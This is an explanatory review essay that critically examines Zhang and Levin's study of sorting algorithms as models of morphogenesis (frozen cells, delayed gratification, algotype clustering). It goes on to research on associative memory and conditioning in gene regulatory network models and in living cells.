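The first swap lowers sortedness because it puts 2 just before 1 and 4 just before 3, but it also brings the row one swap closer to being fully sorted. Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so this ordinary sorting gets a delayed-gratification score of 1.

The earlier proof applies to every swap that bubble sort makes, whether or not some cells are frozen, so bubble sort never goes backwards if you measure progress by inversions. *Sorting by Swaps with Noisy Comparisons* (Gavenčiak, Geissmann and Lengler, 2018) uses inversions and two other measures of disorder. One weights each inversion by the difference between the two numbers, and the other adds up how far every number is from its proper place. Bubble sort's swaps never increase either of these.

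Counting inversions can show when a sorting program makes a row less sorted. On its first pass, Fung's program turns the row 1, 2, 3, 4 into 4, 1, 2, 3, which raises the number of inversions from zero to three.

Sortedness can be a poor guide to how much work is left. The row that runs from 51 to 100 and then from 1 to 50 has only one error, where 1 follows 100, so its sortedness is 99%, but bubble sort needs 2,500 swaps to finish it. The row 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on up to 100, 99 has a sortedness of only 50% but needs just 50 swaps.

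### The case for measuring sortedness

In Zhang and colleagues' model, a tissue's identity determines which neighbours it should have, and the tissue stops moving once it has them. They therefore measure sortedness, which checks each number against its neighbour. They also recognise that something wandering at random would sometimes move away from its goal and then towards it, so they tested whether the scores depended on the number of frozen cells.

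There is a stronger defence that they don't make. If we measured Romeo's progress by how far he still had to walk, every step would count as progress, even when he walked away from Juliet to get round the wall. This measure would hide any successful detour. Counting inversions has the same effect for a program that can only swap neighbours, because the count equals the number of swaps left in an undamaged row. So the inversion argument alone can't rule out that bubble sort takes detours.

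But a detour has to get past the obstacle, and bubble sort never gets past an immovable cell. It doesn't need a detour round a movable one, because a neighbour can swap with it. Selection sort can go round an immovable cell. In the preprint's example, the number 3 can't enter the third position because a frozen cell is there, so it goes to the fourth. Sortedness falls, then recovers when 5 and 6 swap. This looks much more like what James had in mind, yet selection sort is the algorithm whose scores showed no clear trend.

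The trend in the other two algorithms is probably real. Zhang and colleagues found a difference of 0.16 between the central and cell-view versions of bubble sort, which they calculate is 34 times its standard error. By that standard, a rise from 0.24 to 0.37 is much too large to be chance. Frozen cells therefore change the course of the sorting in a consistent direction, which a constant amount of random wobbling wouldn't do.

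A higher score doesn't show that the programs backtrack more, because the score divides by the size of the fall and can go up when a program retreats less. A fall of 20 points followed by a rise of 30 scores 0.5, while a fall of 10 followed by a rise of 20 scores 1. Even with no frozen cells, bubble sort gets about two-thirds of its highest score, and the central versions of bubble and insertion sort showed the same upward trend. A useful null model would be a program that picks at random among the available swaps of out-of-order neighbours, with the same cells frozen. If its scores rose in the same way, the trend would come from the obstacles and the measure, not from anything special about bubble sort.

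### Whether the runs are deterministic

Zhang and colleagues think the backtracking is especially significant because their algorithms make no random choices. People often assume that a program needs randomness to escape a position where every immediate move looks worse. The cells also have no instructions for dealing with a frozen neighbour and don't check whether their moves have worked.

Although the rules are deterministic, two runs from the same starting row may go through different sequences of swaps. The team gave each cell its own thread, a sequence of instructions that a computer carries out alongside others. Unless the programmer fixes the order in which threads take turns, that order depends on the operating system and what else the computer is running.

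In an undamaged row, or one with immovable cells, the order in which the threads run doesn't change bubble sort's final row or its total number of swaps, but it can change sortedness along the way. In the row 3, 5, 2, 4, 1, sortedness falls from 60% to 40% if 5 and 2 swap first, but stays at 60% if 4 and 1 do. The order could therefore affect the delayed-gratification scores, though it can't affect the errors that immovable cells leave behind. Someone could test this by running the same rows several times, or by having the cells take turns in a fixed order.

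### Whether it is still the same program

Levin has also described this work on popular podcasts, which has drawn a different objection. In a technology forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim credits the objection to the podcaster Brett Hall. It holds that Levin stopped studying the original algorithms when he made each number act on its own local rule, and was instead studying a system of many interacting agents. People have known since Conway's Game of Life that such systems can produce complicated patterns from simple rules. The post is mainly about a later part of the study, on rows that mix different algorithms, but the objection would also apply to frozen cells.

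Zhang and colleagues state that they deliberately dropped the assumption of central control, one of two they broke, because tissues have no central controller that moves each cell. They ran the central versions for comparison, and report that these also tolerated some errors and showed delayed gratification. They argue that people who wrote or fully understand the parts of a system can still be wrong about what it can do. They do not claim that anything happened beyond what the rules produce.

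How much the change matters depends on the algorithm. In an undamaged row, central and cell-view bubble sort swap the same pairs of numbers, once each, and differ only in the order of the swaps. The inversion proof covers both. Cell-view selection sort differs much more from the original, making eleven times as many swaps. Hall's objection is therefore a good reason not to describe the selection sort results as a hidden ability of ordinary selection sort. It is weaker against the bubble sort results, and a better objection to those is that most of them are predictable.

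### An earlier test of bubble sort

Researchers had already found that bubble sort could tolerate faults. Ackley (2013), in *Beyond efficiency*, tested it against quicksort and merge sort, two much faster algorithms that can move numbers long distances. He used shuffled decks of 52 cards and made one comparison in ten return a random answer, so about one in 20 was wrong. He added up how far each card ended from its proper place and averaged the total over 1,000 decks.

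Bubble sort was far more accurate than the other two. The documentation for *tensort*, a later family of sorting programs designed with Ackley's test in mind, gives error totals of 202 for quicksort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort. Ackley argued that bubble sort repairs many mistakes because it compares the same cards repeatedly, and limits the damage from the rest because it moves cards only one place at a time. He pointed out that nobody had designed bubble sort to be robust.

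The faster algorithms caught up when they made each comparison six times and took the most common answer. But that works only if the faults are independent. When the faulty comparison also repeated its previous answer half the time, bubble sort's total error rose to nearly 90, while quicksort's exceeded 550 and merge sort's exceeded 650. Quicksort and merge sort both stayed above 250 even when they made each comparison six times.

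Theoretical work supports part of his explanation. Gavenčiak and colleagues analysed a program that repeatedly picks two numbers at random and swaps them if they seem to be out of order, with a fixed chance that each comparison is wrong. If it picks only neighbours, the expected number of inversions eventually settles at a level roughly proportional to the length of the row. If it can pick any two numbers, the expected level is proportional to the square of the length, so the final row is better than a random one only by a constant factor. Swapping only neighbours is slower, however, because the number of steps needed grows with the square of the length, whereas their experiments suggest that the other method is almost n times faster for n numbers. *Sort well with energy-constrained comparisons* (2016) also found that swapping only neighbours gives a better result in the long run, using a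 model in which mistakes are more likely when the numbers are similar.

Other tests make bubble sort look less special. *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári, 2009) had already tested six standard sorting algorithms by adding random noise to the numbers before each comparison. Bubble sort was the most accurate, but merge sort came second with far fewer comparisons. The paper recommends merge sort when both speed and accuracy matter. A round-robin tournament, which compares every pair once and ranks the numbers by their wins, was more accurate than bubble sort and needed no more comparisons. *Which sorting algorithm is most robust to noisy comparisons?* (anirudhajith, 2025) ranked bubble sort third of eight algorithms in a simulation that sorted 100 numbers with noisy comparisons. Cocktail shaker sort, a version of bubble sort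 that passes along the row in both directions, came first.

Insertion sort came last in that ranking even though it also moves numbers one place at a time, so short moves can't be enough by themselves. It places each number once and doesn't recheck it, and Elmenreich and colleagues found that a single wrong comparison can upset the order of all the other numbers. Bubble sort goes over the row again, which gives it more chances to detect a mistake.

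Ackley tested sorting programs whose comparisons were sometimes wrong, while Zhang and colleagues tested programs in which some swaps failed. Repeated checking helps with wrong comparisons because a later one may be right. It doesn't help a number stuck behind an immovable cell, because the swap will fail even if every comparison is correct.

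## Sorting arrays that mix two programs

In the second half of their study, Zhang and colleagues let cells in the same row follow different sorting rules. They call a cell's rule its algotype, and they assigned algotypes at random at the start of each run. No cell could detect its own algotype or a neighbour's. The mixed rows still sorted completely, and cells with the same algotype tended to gather together during sorting. Zhang and colleagues call this clustering "a most unexpected behavior". They compare the rows to chimeras, animals whose bodies contain cells from different lineages.

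### How much work mixed rows take

| Mix | Midpoint of the two pure versions | Swaps reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and insertion | 2,466 | 2,476 |
| Bubble and selection | 1,772 | 1,741 |
| Insertion and selection | 1,789 | 1,535 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a mixed row's efficiency is roughly the average of its two algorithms' efficiencies. This is only approximate for insertion and selection sort, which needed 14% fewer swaps when mixed than the average of their separate swap counts.

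The result for bubble and insertion sort follows from the rules. In the leftmost pair of neighbours that are out of order, the smaller number can move left under either rule because everything to its left is in order, so the row can't get stuck. Each swap still removes exactly one inversion, so the expected number of swaps is 2,475, however many cells follow each rule.

### Why clustering starts and ends near 0.5

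The aggregation value is the share of cells whose left-hand neighbour has the same algotype. With two equally likely algotypes, about half of the cells match that neighbour by chance, so the value starts at about 0.5.

If all the numbers are different, the share of neighbors with matching algotypes must end where it started, at half. The finished row always runs from 1 to 100, so 37 always ends up next to 38. The team assigned algotypes at random, without regard to the numbers, so the algotypes of 37 and 38 match half the time. Any clustering has to appear during the sort and disappear before the end.

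With three algotypes, only a third of the pairs should match by chance. Zhang and colleagues report a peak of 0.62 for a mix of all three, but also write that the value started at 0.5 in every case, which doesn't fit their formula. They give no control result for this mix.

### How large the effect is

As a control, the team ran rows in which the two algotypes were really the same algorithm under different labels.

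| Mix | Peak | Control peak | Difference | Point in the run at which the mix peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 19% |

The control peaks look too high. If both labels stand for the same rule, they can't affect how the cells move, so someone could assign them after the sort. At any fixed point in the run, the average over many control runs must therefore be about 0.5.

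The figures make sense if the team averaged the highest value from each control run. In a single row with random labels, the aggregation value has a standard deviation of about 0.05. It drifts up and down as the numbers move, so its highest point in a run will be above 0.5. If the line in the preprint's figure averages all the runs at each moment, this would also explain why the caption says the control shows no significant deviation from 50%.

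It is less clear how the team calculated the peaks for the real mixes. If these peaks are also averages of each run's highest value, the effect is the difference in the table, between 0.04 and 0.12. But Zhang and colleagues give one time for each peak, which suggests they read the peaks from an averaged curve. In that case the right comparison is with 0.5, and the effect is between 0.15 and 0.22. The same caption gives the peak as 60%, which would make the effect 0.10. The preprint also doesn't state which algorithm each control used, although it names the controls after the mixes.

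The clustering is probably real whichever of these readings is correct. The control peaks had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05 over 100 runs. If the mixed rows varied about as much, even a difference of 0.04 would be about seven standard errors. The clusters are small, though. A row with an aggregation value of 0.72 has about 28 blocks of matching cells, with an average length of 3.6 cells, compared with about 2 in a random row.

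### How cells separate without detecting type

Zhang and colleagues suggest that cells running a more efficient algorithm reach their positions first and gather there, until the slower cells catch up and separate them. When every cell ran selection sort, sorting took fewer than half as many swaps as with either of the other two algorithms.

The table below shows how this could work in a row of six numbers. In it, *s* marks a selection cell, whose first target is the left end of the row, and *b* marks a bubble cell. Suppose the selection cells act first.

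| What happens | Row afterwards | Matching neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4b, 3s, 6b, 5s, 2b, 1s | 0 of 5 |
| 1 swaps with 4 | 1s, 3s, 6b, 5s, 2b, 4b | 2 of 5 |
| 5 swaps with 6 | 1s, 3s, 5s, 6b, 2b, 4b | 4 of 5 |
| 2 moves left three places | 1s, 2b, 3s, 5s, 6b, 4b | 2 of 5 |
| 4 moves left two places | 1s, 2b, 3s, 4b, 5s, 6b | 0 of 5 |

After two swaps, the selection cells fill the left half of the row and the bubble cells fill the right half. The bubble cells then move and break up both groups. Every step compares only numbers. Most rows won't separate this neatly, but selection cells can always jump to the left, while bubble cells have to move one place at a time.

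Bubble and insertion sort need the same number of swaps, so the total can't explain why their cells cluster. The cells do differ in when they move. Bubble cells never wait, but an insertion cell waits until everything to its left is in order, so insertion cells towards the right of the row do nothing for much of the run unless a neighbour moves them.

This waiting should be enough to push cells of the same kind together. Suppose two waiting insertion cells hold 6 and 2, in that order, with a bubble cell between them. The bubble cell can stay only if its number is at least 6 and at most 2, which is impossible, so it swaps its way out. A group of bubble cells between them would leave too. About half of all pairs of successive waiting cells are in the wrong order, so bubble cells leave those gaps and crowd into the others. Clustering in this mix peaked early, 21% of the way through, when many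 insertion cells would still have been waiting.

The speed explanation is therefore plausible if speed means how far and how early cells move. Fast and slow runners on a track separate without checking who is fast, and cells could likewise cluster without using information about algotypes. This makes the clustering less mysterious than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they write that nobody could have predicted it in advance because none of the algorithms uses that information. The size and timing of the peaks would be much harder to work out without running the program.

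Something similar happens among bacteria. *Spontaneous spatial sorting by cell shape in growing colonies of rod-like bacteria* (2025) describes colonies with roughly equal numbers of two kinds of cell, one more elongated than the other. The more elongated cells gradually made up more of the colony's edge because mechanical interactions often let them break through from the inside.

Cells that do respond to each other's type can also separate. In *Eph-ephrin-mediated differential persistence as a mechanism for cell sorting* (2025), researchers mixed cells carrying two different surface proteins that interact on contact. They measured separation with an index on which 0.5 means perfectly mixed and values near 1 mean almost complete separation. The mixture reached about 0.8 after 200 minutes, while the control stayed around 0.5. This index differs from the aggregation value, so the two experiments'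 figures aren't directly comparable. But both experiments produced separation, so separation alone doesn't show whether cells recognise their own kind.

### What repeated numbers add

Zhang and colleagues then used rows containing ten copies of each number from 1 to 10. In the finished row, every 4 must still come before every 5, but the ten 4s can be in any order, so clusters can remain after sorting.

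They did when one of the two algorithms was selection sort. Final aggregation averaged 0.65 for bubble with selection and 0.70 for insertion with selection. For bubble with insertion, aggregation peaked at 0.63, 13% of the way through. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the speed explanation, because selection sort is more efficient than the other two, which are about equal.

But clusters of bubble and insertion cells couldn't have lasted, whatever their speeds. Both rules swap a number only with a neighbour that is strictly larger or smaller, so equal numbers can never pass each other. The 4s, for example, must finish in the same left-to-right order they started in. The team assigned their algotypes at random, so the aggregation value has to return to about 0.5 when sorting ends.

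Selection cells can jump over equal numbers, so cells with the same number can change order. A selection cell holding a 1 can reach the left end early, and a bubble cell that arrives later with another 1 stops behind it, because bubble cells don't swap with equal numbers. If every selection cell got ahead of every bubble cell with the same number, the final value would be 0.80. The reported values are half to two-thirds of the way from chance to 0.80, so arriving early seems to matter a good deal.

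Some of the preprint's numbers conflict. Zhang and colleagues describe both final values as higher than the peaks with different numbers, but 0.65 is lower than 0.72. They also give a maximum of 0.69 for bubble with selection and place it at the very end of the run, where the reported average was 0.65.

### Rules that sort in opposite directions

The team also mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards. Each row started with a sortedness of about 50%, measured against the upward order.

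| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | Final sortedness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5% |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.7% |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.3% |

Bubble sort prevailed over selection sort and insertion sort, and selection sort prevailed over insertion sort. Insertion sort lost both times because an insertion cell can't move until everything to its left is in the order it sorts towards, and the opposing cells keep disturbing that order. Bubble sort's advantage over selection sort is harder to explain. When those two were mixed, sortedness dropped sharply, recovered to about 48% and then fell again.

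All three mixes ended with higher aggregation values than they started with. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the cells had stopped moving by then. They write in a caption that nothing changes after the end point, but elsewhere that individual cells can still move.

With some rules the row can never settle. The web demonstration *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* mixes cells that sort in ascending order with cells that sort in descending order, all of which compare themselves with both neighbours. When an ascending cell is next to a descending cell with a different number, their order is wrong under one cell's rule. Swapping them makes it wrong under the other's, so they keep swapping for ever if nothing else intervenes.

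These cells also shouldn't cluster. Suppose the computer keeps picking a pair of neighbours at random and swaps them if either cell's rule calls for it. An upward and a downward cell with different numbers always swap. A swap between two cells of the same kind doesn't change the pattern of kinds. The numbers therefore don't affect where the two kinds go, and a random pattern stays random. The demonstration presents this mixed row as an example of clustering but reports no measurements.

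This case shows that agents following different local strategies don't always separate, though a forum post by vladiim claims, among other things, that they obviously will. Whether they separate depends on how the strategies affect movement, so Zhang and colleagues needed an experiment or an argument about the particular rules to establish their result.

### Whether clustering is a goal

Zhang and colleagues interpret the clustering of cells as well as report it. They describe algotypes as including tendencies such as "preferring to associate with their 'kin'", and they take the repeated-number results to show that clustering can aim for a specific value, such as 0.69, instead of increasing as far as possible. Levin has since placed such findings in a wider theory. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he says that he regards all physical things as interfaces to patterns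 from a non-physical space.

A process can settle at the same value every time without having that value as a goal. The control rows, for example, average 0.5 at every moment, but nobody would call 0.5 their goal. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a goal requires a system to have some ability to reach its target despite obstacles. A thermostat set to 20 degrees heats a cold room and stops heating a warm one. If the rows had 0.69 as a goal, they should likewise rise to it from below and fall to it from above.

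Once the numbers are in order, nothing in the program restores lost clusters or breaks up excessive ones. If a row of repeated numbers is in order from the start, no bubble or insertion cell has a neighbour to swap with, however the algotypes are arranged. A selection cell finds only smaller or equal numbers on its way to its own position, so it doesn't move either. The aggregation value therefore stays where it started, whether that is 0.2 or 0.8.

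Clusters might recover if they are broken up while a row is still being sorted. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but an experimenter could pause a run when aggregation peaks, shuffle the algotypes among the cells and let the run continue. If aggregation rose again, that wouldn't by itself show that clustering was a goal, because cells that still move differently could simply separate again. It would be stronger evidence if rows disturbed at the same stage of sorting returned to the same aggregation value whether the experimenter had raised or lowered it.

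### Tests that remain to be done

One test of the speed explanation would give every cell the same rule but let half of them act more often. With bubble sort, the fast cells might get ten turns for every one the slow cells get. If speed causes the clustering, clustering should appear in these rows, grow as the difference in speed increases and vanish when the speeds are equal. A second experiment could slow down selection cells until they took as long as bubble cells to sort a row. Any clustering that remained would need another cause, such as every selection cell initially heading for the left end.

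Nobody appears to have published either experiment or an independent replication of the clustering result. The Levin Lab's *Preprints* list, which runs to September 2026, has no title about sorting arrays after the 2023 preprint. Levin and Goldstein discussed the work with the neuroscientist Karl Friston in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, but the episode notes mention no new experiment.

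Zhang and colleagues also predict that if researchers mixed stem cells from different species of flatworm in one body, the tissue would form a patchwork of islands, each with the identity of one species. They expect this even without molecules that make cells of the same species stick together. Their model gives this only limited support. Its islands are a few cells long, and when no numbers repeat, they disappear by the time the row is sorted. The patchwork would last only if many cells were interchangeable, like the repeated numbers, or if the rearrangement stopped early.

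## Gene networks that appear to learn

A sorting cell follows the same rule throughout a run, and the order of the row is the only record of what has happened. Gene networks can also follow fixed rules while events change their state. Levin and others report that these changes in state are enough for some models of gene networks to appear to learn. They tested the models with a procedure that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov used on dogs.

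### How to model a gene network

A gene holds the instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. Some proteins turn other genes up or down, and a set of genes that affect one another in this way is called a gene regulatory network. In a model, each gene or protein is a node and each effect is a link. The simplest models treat every gene as on or off and give it a logical rule, such as "on if A is on and B is off". More detailed models use differential equations to describe how fast the amount of each substance changes, depending on the amounts of the others.

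Suppose that a protein M turns on its own gene and also breaks down steadily. A made-up equation for this is

dM/dt = 10M²/(9 + M²) − M

The left side is the rate at which the amount of M changes. The fraction is the rate at which the cell makes M. It rises with M but never reaches 10, because there is a limit to how fast a gene can work. The squares mean that two copies of M have to act together. The last term is the rate at which M breaks down.

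Production and breakdown balance when M is 0, 1 or 9. If M is 2, the cell makes about 3.1 units in the time it loses 2, so M grows until it reaches 9. If M is 0.5, the cell makes about 0.27 units in the time it loses 0.5, so M falls to 0. So if a brief signal pushes M from 0 to above 1, M settles at 9 and stays there after the signal ends.

A system with two such resting states is bistable. Sorek, Balaban and Loewenstein (2013), in *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, attribute bistability to positive feedback combined with a ceiling on production. They note that biologists have found bistability in natural gene networks, including the one that controls how the gut bacterium *E. coli* responds to lactose.

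### A latch that passes Pavlov's test

Food makes a dog salivate, but a bell doesn't. Pavlov's procedure is to present the two together, usually several times, and then ring the bell alone. If the dog now salivates, it has associated the bell with food. Psychologists call the food an unconditioned stimulus, because the dog responds to it without training, and the bell a conditioned stimulus.

To try this on a model of a gene network, a researcher picks one node to stand for the food, another for the bell and a third for salivation. At first, raising the food node must change the salivation node, but raising the bell node must not. The researcher then raises the food and bell nodes together, lets the network settle, and raises the bell node alone.

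A network can pass this test with very little machinery. It needs a latch, a component that stays on once something has switched it on, as M does. Two rules are enough:

```
memory turns on if food and bell occur together, and then stays on
response occurs if food is present, or if bell is present and memory is on
```

| Step | Food | Bell | Memory afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | off | no |
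| 2 | yes | no | off | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | on | yes |
| 4 | no | no | on | no |
| 5 | no | yes | on | yes |

The bell rings alone in steps 1 and 5, but only step 5 produces a response. The only lasting change between them is that memory went from off to on. The rules and links stayed the same. A system with fixed connections can therefore store experience in its state, and its wiring diagram would look the same before and after training.

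Synthetic biologists, who build new genetic circuits into living cells, have made such a network on purpose. *Using Sub-Network Combinations to Scale Up an Enumeration Method* (Xi and Ouyang, 2016) describes one that another group put into *E. coli*. It has two components that need both of their inputs, one that needs only one, and a memory that holds a single on-off value, which is exactly what the two rules above need. A few weeks earlier, Nesbeth, Zaikin and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Synthetic biology routes to bio-artificial intelligence* that nobody had yet built an artificial learning system in a single cell, so they either missed this circuit or didn't count it.

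The bacterial circuit shows that real genes can carry out the rules, but its builders knew what it would do. Xi and Ouyang tested every possible wiring of three nodes to see which other networks could do the same. Three nodes have nine possible links, including those from a node to itself, and each link can be activating, inhibiting or absent, which makes 3⁹, or 19,683, wirings. They tried each one with 10,000 random settings for quantities such as production rates. Only 101 wirings turned memory on and kept it on in more than 0.7% of the settings. They found that the whole task, including the response to the bell, was too complex for any network of three nodes.

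### How designed circuits forget

*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (Fernando, Liekens and colleagues, 2008) presents a design for an *E. coli* circuit whose memory fades, unlike a latch, which holds its memory until something resets it. The team simulated the circuit but did not build it.

Each stimulus in their circuit has its own "weight" protein, which acts as a connection strength does in a neural network. The cell makes the response protein when a stimulus and its weight protein are both present. It makes more of a stimulus's weight protein when that stimulus and the response protein are both present. The cell always contains some of the weight protein for food but starts with none for the bell, so the bell does nothing at first. When food and bell come together, the food triggers the response protein, and the cell begins to make the bell's weight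 protein.

If *w* is the amount of the bell's weight protein and *p* is the amount of response protein, the equation has the form

dw/dt = v · s · p²/(K² + p²) − δw

Here *s* is close to 1 when the bell signal is present and close to 0 when it isn't. The maximum production rate is *v*, *K* is the amount of *p* that gives half that rate, and *δ* is the fraction of *w* that breaks down per second.

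In the simulation, food and bell occurred together for 20 minutes. Eight hours later, the bell alone still triggered a full response, though the concentration of *w* had fallen to 56 nanomolar. By about 10.5 hours, the concentration was down to 22.8 nanomolar, and after that the bell no longer worked. These figures imply that *w* halves roughly every two hours, so if a cell started with twice as much, the memory would last only about two hours longer.

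Sorek and colleagues used a protein with two stable levels, like M, and added random fluctuations. Pairing food with the bell makes a jump to the high level more likely but not certain, so repeated training helps. In their example, the first two pairings had no lasting effect, and the third switched the protein to its high level. The bell alone then triggered the response until the network had received food without the bell four times, which switched the protein back to its low level.

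### Memory in networks that nobody designed to learn

Conditioning would be more surprising in a network that biologists had modelled for some other reason. *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory* (Biswas, Manicka and colleagues, 2021) predicted from on-off models that gene networks in a wide range of organisms have several kinds of memory, including Pavlovian conditioning. *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (Biswas, Clawson and Levin, 2022) then tested 35 published differential-equation models of networks of genes, proteins and other molecules, including those of daily rhythms and cell division.

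The team tried every way of assigning the roles of food, bell and response to a network's nodes. A network with three nodes has six possible assignments, and one with ten, the average size, has 720 (10 × 9 × 8). The team kept only the assignments in which the food node affected the response node and the bell node did not affect it, and then looked for five kinds of memory.

| Kind | Training | Evidence of memory |
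|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | Food alone | The response stays changed after training |
| Pairing | Food and bell together | The response stays changed after training |
| Transfer | Food alone | The bell now triggers the response |
| Associative | Food and bell together | The bell now triggers the response |
| Consolidation | Food and bell together | The bell triggers the response after a waiting period |

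A network's score for each kind of memory is the share of its remaining assignments that show it. These scores can be based on very few assignments. One three-node network scored 50% for unconditioned memory because two of its six assignments passed the first check and one of those two showed it.

Biswas and colleagues report memory in all but four of the 35 models, though they write in their discussion that every model had some. Three of the four without memory had fewer than four nodes, which fits Xi and Ouyang's finding about three-node networks. The memories depended little on the exact conditions. The team normally raised a node to 100 times its usual level during training, but about half of the models had just as many memories with weaker stimuli. Random fluctuations increased the number of memories by 20% on average. Many memories also lasted, but 12 of the 30 networks with unconditioned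 memory lost more than half of theirs over long waits.

A null model is essential because each network has so many possible assignments. If one assignment in a hundred showed memory by accident, a ten-node network with 720 testable assignments would have about seven that did. Finding at least one memory in nearly every network is therefore weak evidence that biological networks are special.

For comparison, the team generated 500 random networks of ten nodes, with similar numbers and arrangements of links. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks, and the random networks more often had no memory at all. The biological networks also kept more of their memories when the team added and deleted links at random.

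But random networks did better when the team trained two associations at the same time. About half of them kept both, whereas only two biological networks did, and only for some assignments. When the team trained one association after the other, every network of either type lost both. In this respect the networks differ greatly from a dog, which can learn about a bell one week and a light the next.

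The results of Biswas and colleagues support the claim that most kinds of memory are less common in random networks, which is narrower than their conclusion that random networks "do not show similar memory behavior". They suggest that evolution may have favoured memory. It may also be that biologists tend to publish models of networks that do something interesting, such as keep time or switch between states, and that such networks store information better than random ones. Comparing the 35 models with random networks that also keep time or switch between states would help separate these explanations.

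Sevlever, Waisman and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent memory in network topologies following temporary stimuli*, give reasons to expect the second explanation to matter. In their models, positive feedback sustains long-term memory, especially when it makes a circuit bistable, and some kinds of negative feedback erase it. Circuits that oscillate can store information even without positive feedback, because a temporary signal shifts the timing of their cycles and the shift remains after the signal ends.

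This also affects how surprising the memories are. The people who built the 35 models apparently weren't looking for conditioning, so they didn't write it in and may not have predicted it. But positive feedback in a wiring diagram gives an engineer good reason to test for memory. Finding which of the 720 assignments have it may still require simulation, though the survey doesn't rule out a shorter method.

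The team also studied habituation, a weakening of the response when a stimulus is repeated. They see it as a model of how a drug stops working after long use. Habituation occurred in 27 of the 35 models, and in 17 of those the researchers found a stimulus to another node that restored the response. They hope doctors could use such stimuli on patients without editing genes. Random networks also showed habituation, on average in 10% to 20% of their assignments.

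### What conditioning does to causal emergence

Goldstein and Levin, who both worked on the sorting study, have since looked for a change in the network as a whole. Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) report such a change in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*. The journal published an erratum in February 2026.

According to *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, a system shows causal emergence if its large-scale states have stronger causal effects than the small-scale states that make them up. *Consilience in Causation* attributes this to noise: a description that groups many detailed states together can ignore random differences among them, so it may predict what happens next more reliably.

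Researchers measure this in several ways. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020), which Pigozzi and colleagues cite, uses information theory to test whether a feature of the whole system predicts the system's future in a way that the separate parts don't.

In a simple example, two genes are each on or off. At every step both take new values at random, but whether they match never changes. If all four starting combinations are equally likely, knowing only the value of one gene doesn't help predict the next step, while knowing only that the two match is enough to predict that they will still match. All the predictive information, one bit, is in the relationship between the genes rather than in either gene alone.

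So a rise in causal emergence means that the network's overall state now carries more of this kind of information about its future. The network still follows its equations, since the rule for the two genes already guarantees that they will keep matching. The rise also isn't a direct measure of learning. To link it to learned association, a researcher would want to see that it doesn't happen when the network receives the same food and bell stimuli at separate times.

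### Searching for states that withstand disturbance

Training uses one fixed procedure, but researchers have also automated a broader search for what network models can do. They tracked the amounts of chosen pairs of substances in 30 published models, which gave 432 cases. A program set the starting amounts in a model, ran it and recorded the amounts at which the chosen pair settled. It then picked a target unlike the results so far and adjusted the starting amounts to try to reach it. In 290 runs, this method found a wider range of final states than 900 runs with random starting amounts. The known abilities of these models therefore depended partly on how much people had searched and how good their method was.

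The researchers then disturbed the running models by adding random noise, suddenly changing the amounts, or placing "walls" that blocked the path the amounts would normally take. Some models still reached the same final state after loops and detours, while others got stuck at a wall or ended in a different state. This is closer than conditioning to James's test of whether an animal can reach the same end by another route.

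But surviving a push is weak evidence of competence, because every stable state withstands small enough pushes, just as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. In the made-up equation, M returns to 9 if someone pushes it down to 2, but falls to 0 if they push it down to 0.5. Walls are a harder test because they block the direct path back.

### Evidence from living cells

Apart from the circuit in *E. coli*, all the conditioning described so far took place in computer models. These models leave out most of the cell around the network and may use the wrong production and breakdown rates. There is strong laboratory evidence that a single cell's past affects its behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a natural cell can learn an association.

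Bacteria respond more strongly to a shortage of phosphate if they have already been through one. Fernando and colleagues class this as sensitization, which differs from association because it involves one stimulus rather than a link between two.

The best-known claim that a single cell can learn an association concerns *Paramecium*, a freshwater organism. Experimenters paired a vibration with an electric shock until the vibration alone made the organism retreat. But Fernando and colleagues point out that the experiment did not rule out pseudo-conditioning, in which the shocks alone make an organism react to other stimuli. Ruling it out would require a control group that receives the same shocks and vibrations at separate times. In 2013, Sorek and colleagues described the findings as disputed and called for further experiments.

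The transfer memory in Biswas and colleagues' list has the same form as pseudo-conditioning, since the bell begins to trigger the response after food alone. A biologist who tested only for a response to the bell after paired training could mistake transfer memory for an association. The two-rule latch doesn't allow this mistake, because food alone leaves its memory off.

*Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks* (2025) describes natural *E. coli* as capable of temporal associative learning, which means relating stimuli that tend to occur together in a certain order. For instance, a rise in temperature can signal to a bacterium entering a gut that it will soon be without oxygen. But Fernando and colleagues attribute this kind of anticipation to evolution over many generations, and a bacterium that inherits the response doesn't need to learn it. To show learning,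 an experimenter would have to reverse the order of the signals during one cell's lifetime and see whether that cell's response changed too.

Human cells can also respond to the timing of past stimuli. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues published an experiment on two lines of non-neural human cells engineered to make a light-producing enzyme when a protein called CREB was active. Four spaced pulses of a chemical made the cells produce more of the enzyme, and for longer, than one unbroken pulse did. People and animals similarly remember more from spaced practice than from cramming. When the researchers blocked CREB, the advantage of spacing disappeared. CREB also matters for memory in the brain, and Lissek (2025) considers gene programs that use such proteins a promising mechanism for learning in single cells.

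The experiment is good evidence that cells outside the nervous system share some of the mechanisms of memory. It did not test Pavlovian conditioning, because nobody trained the cells to respond to one stimulus as a sign of another.

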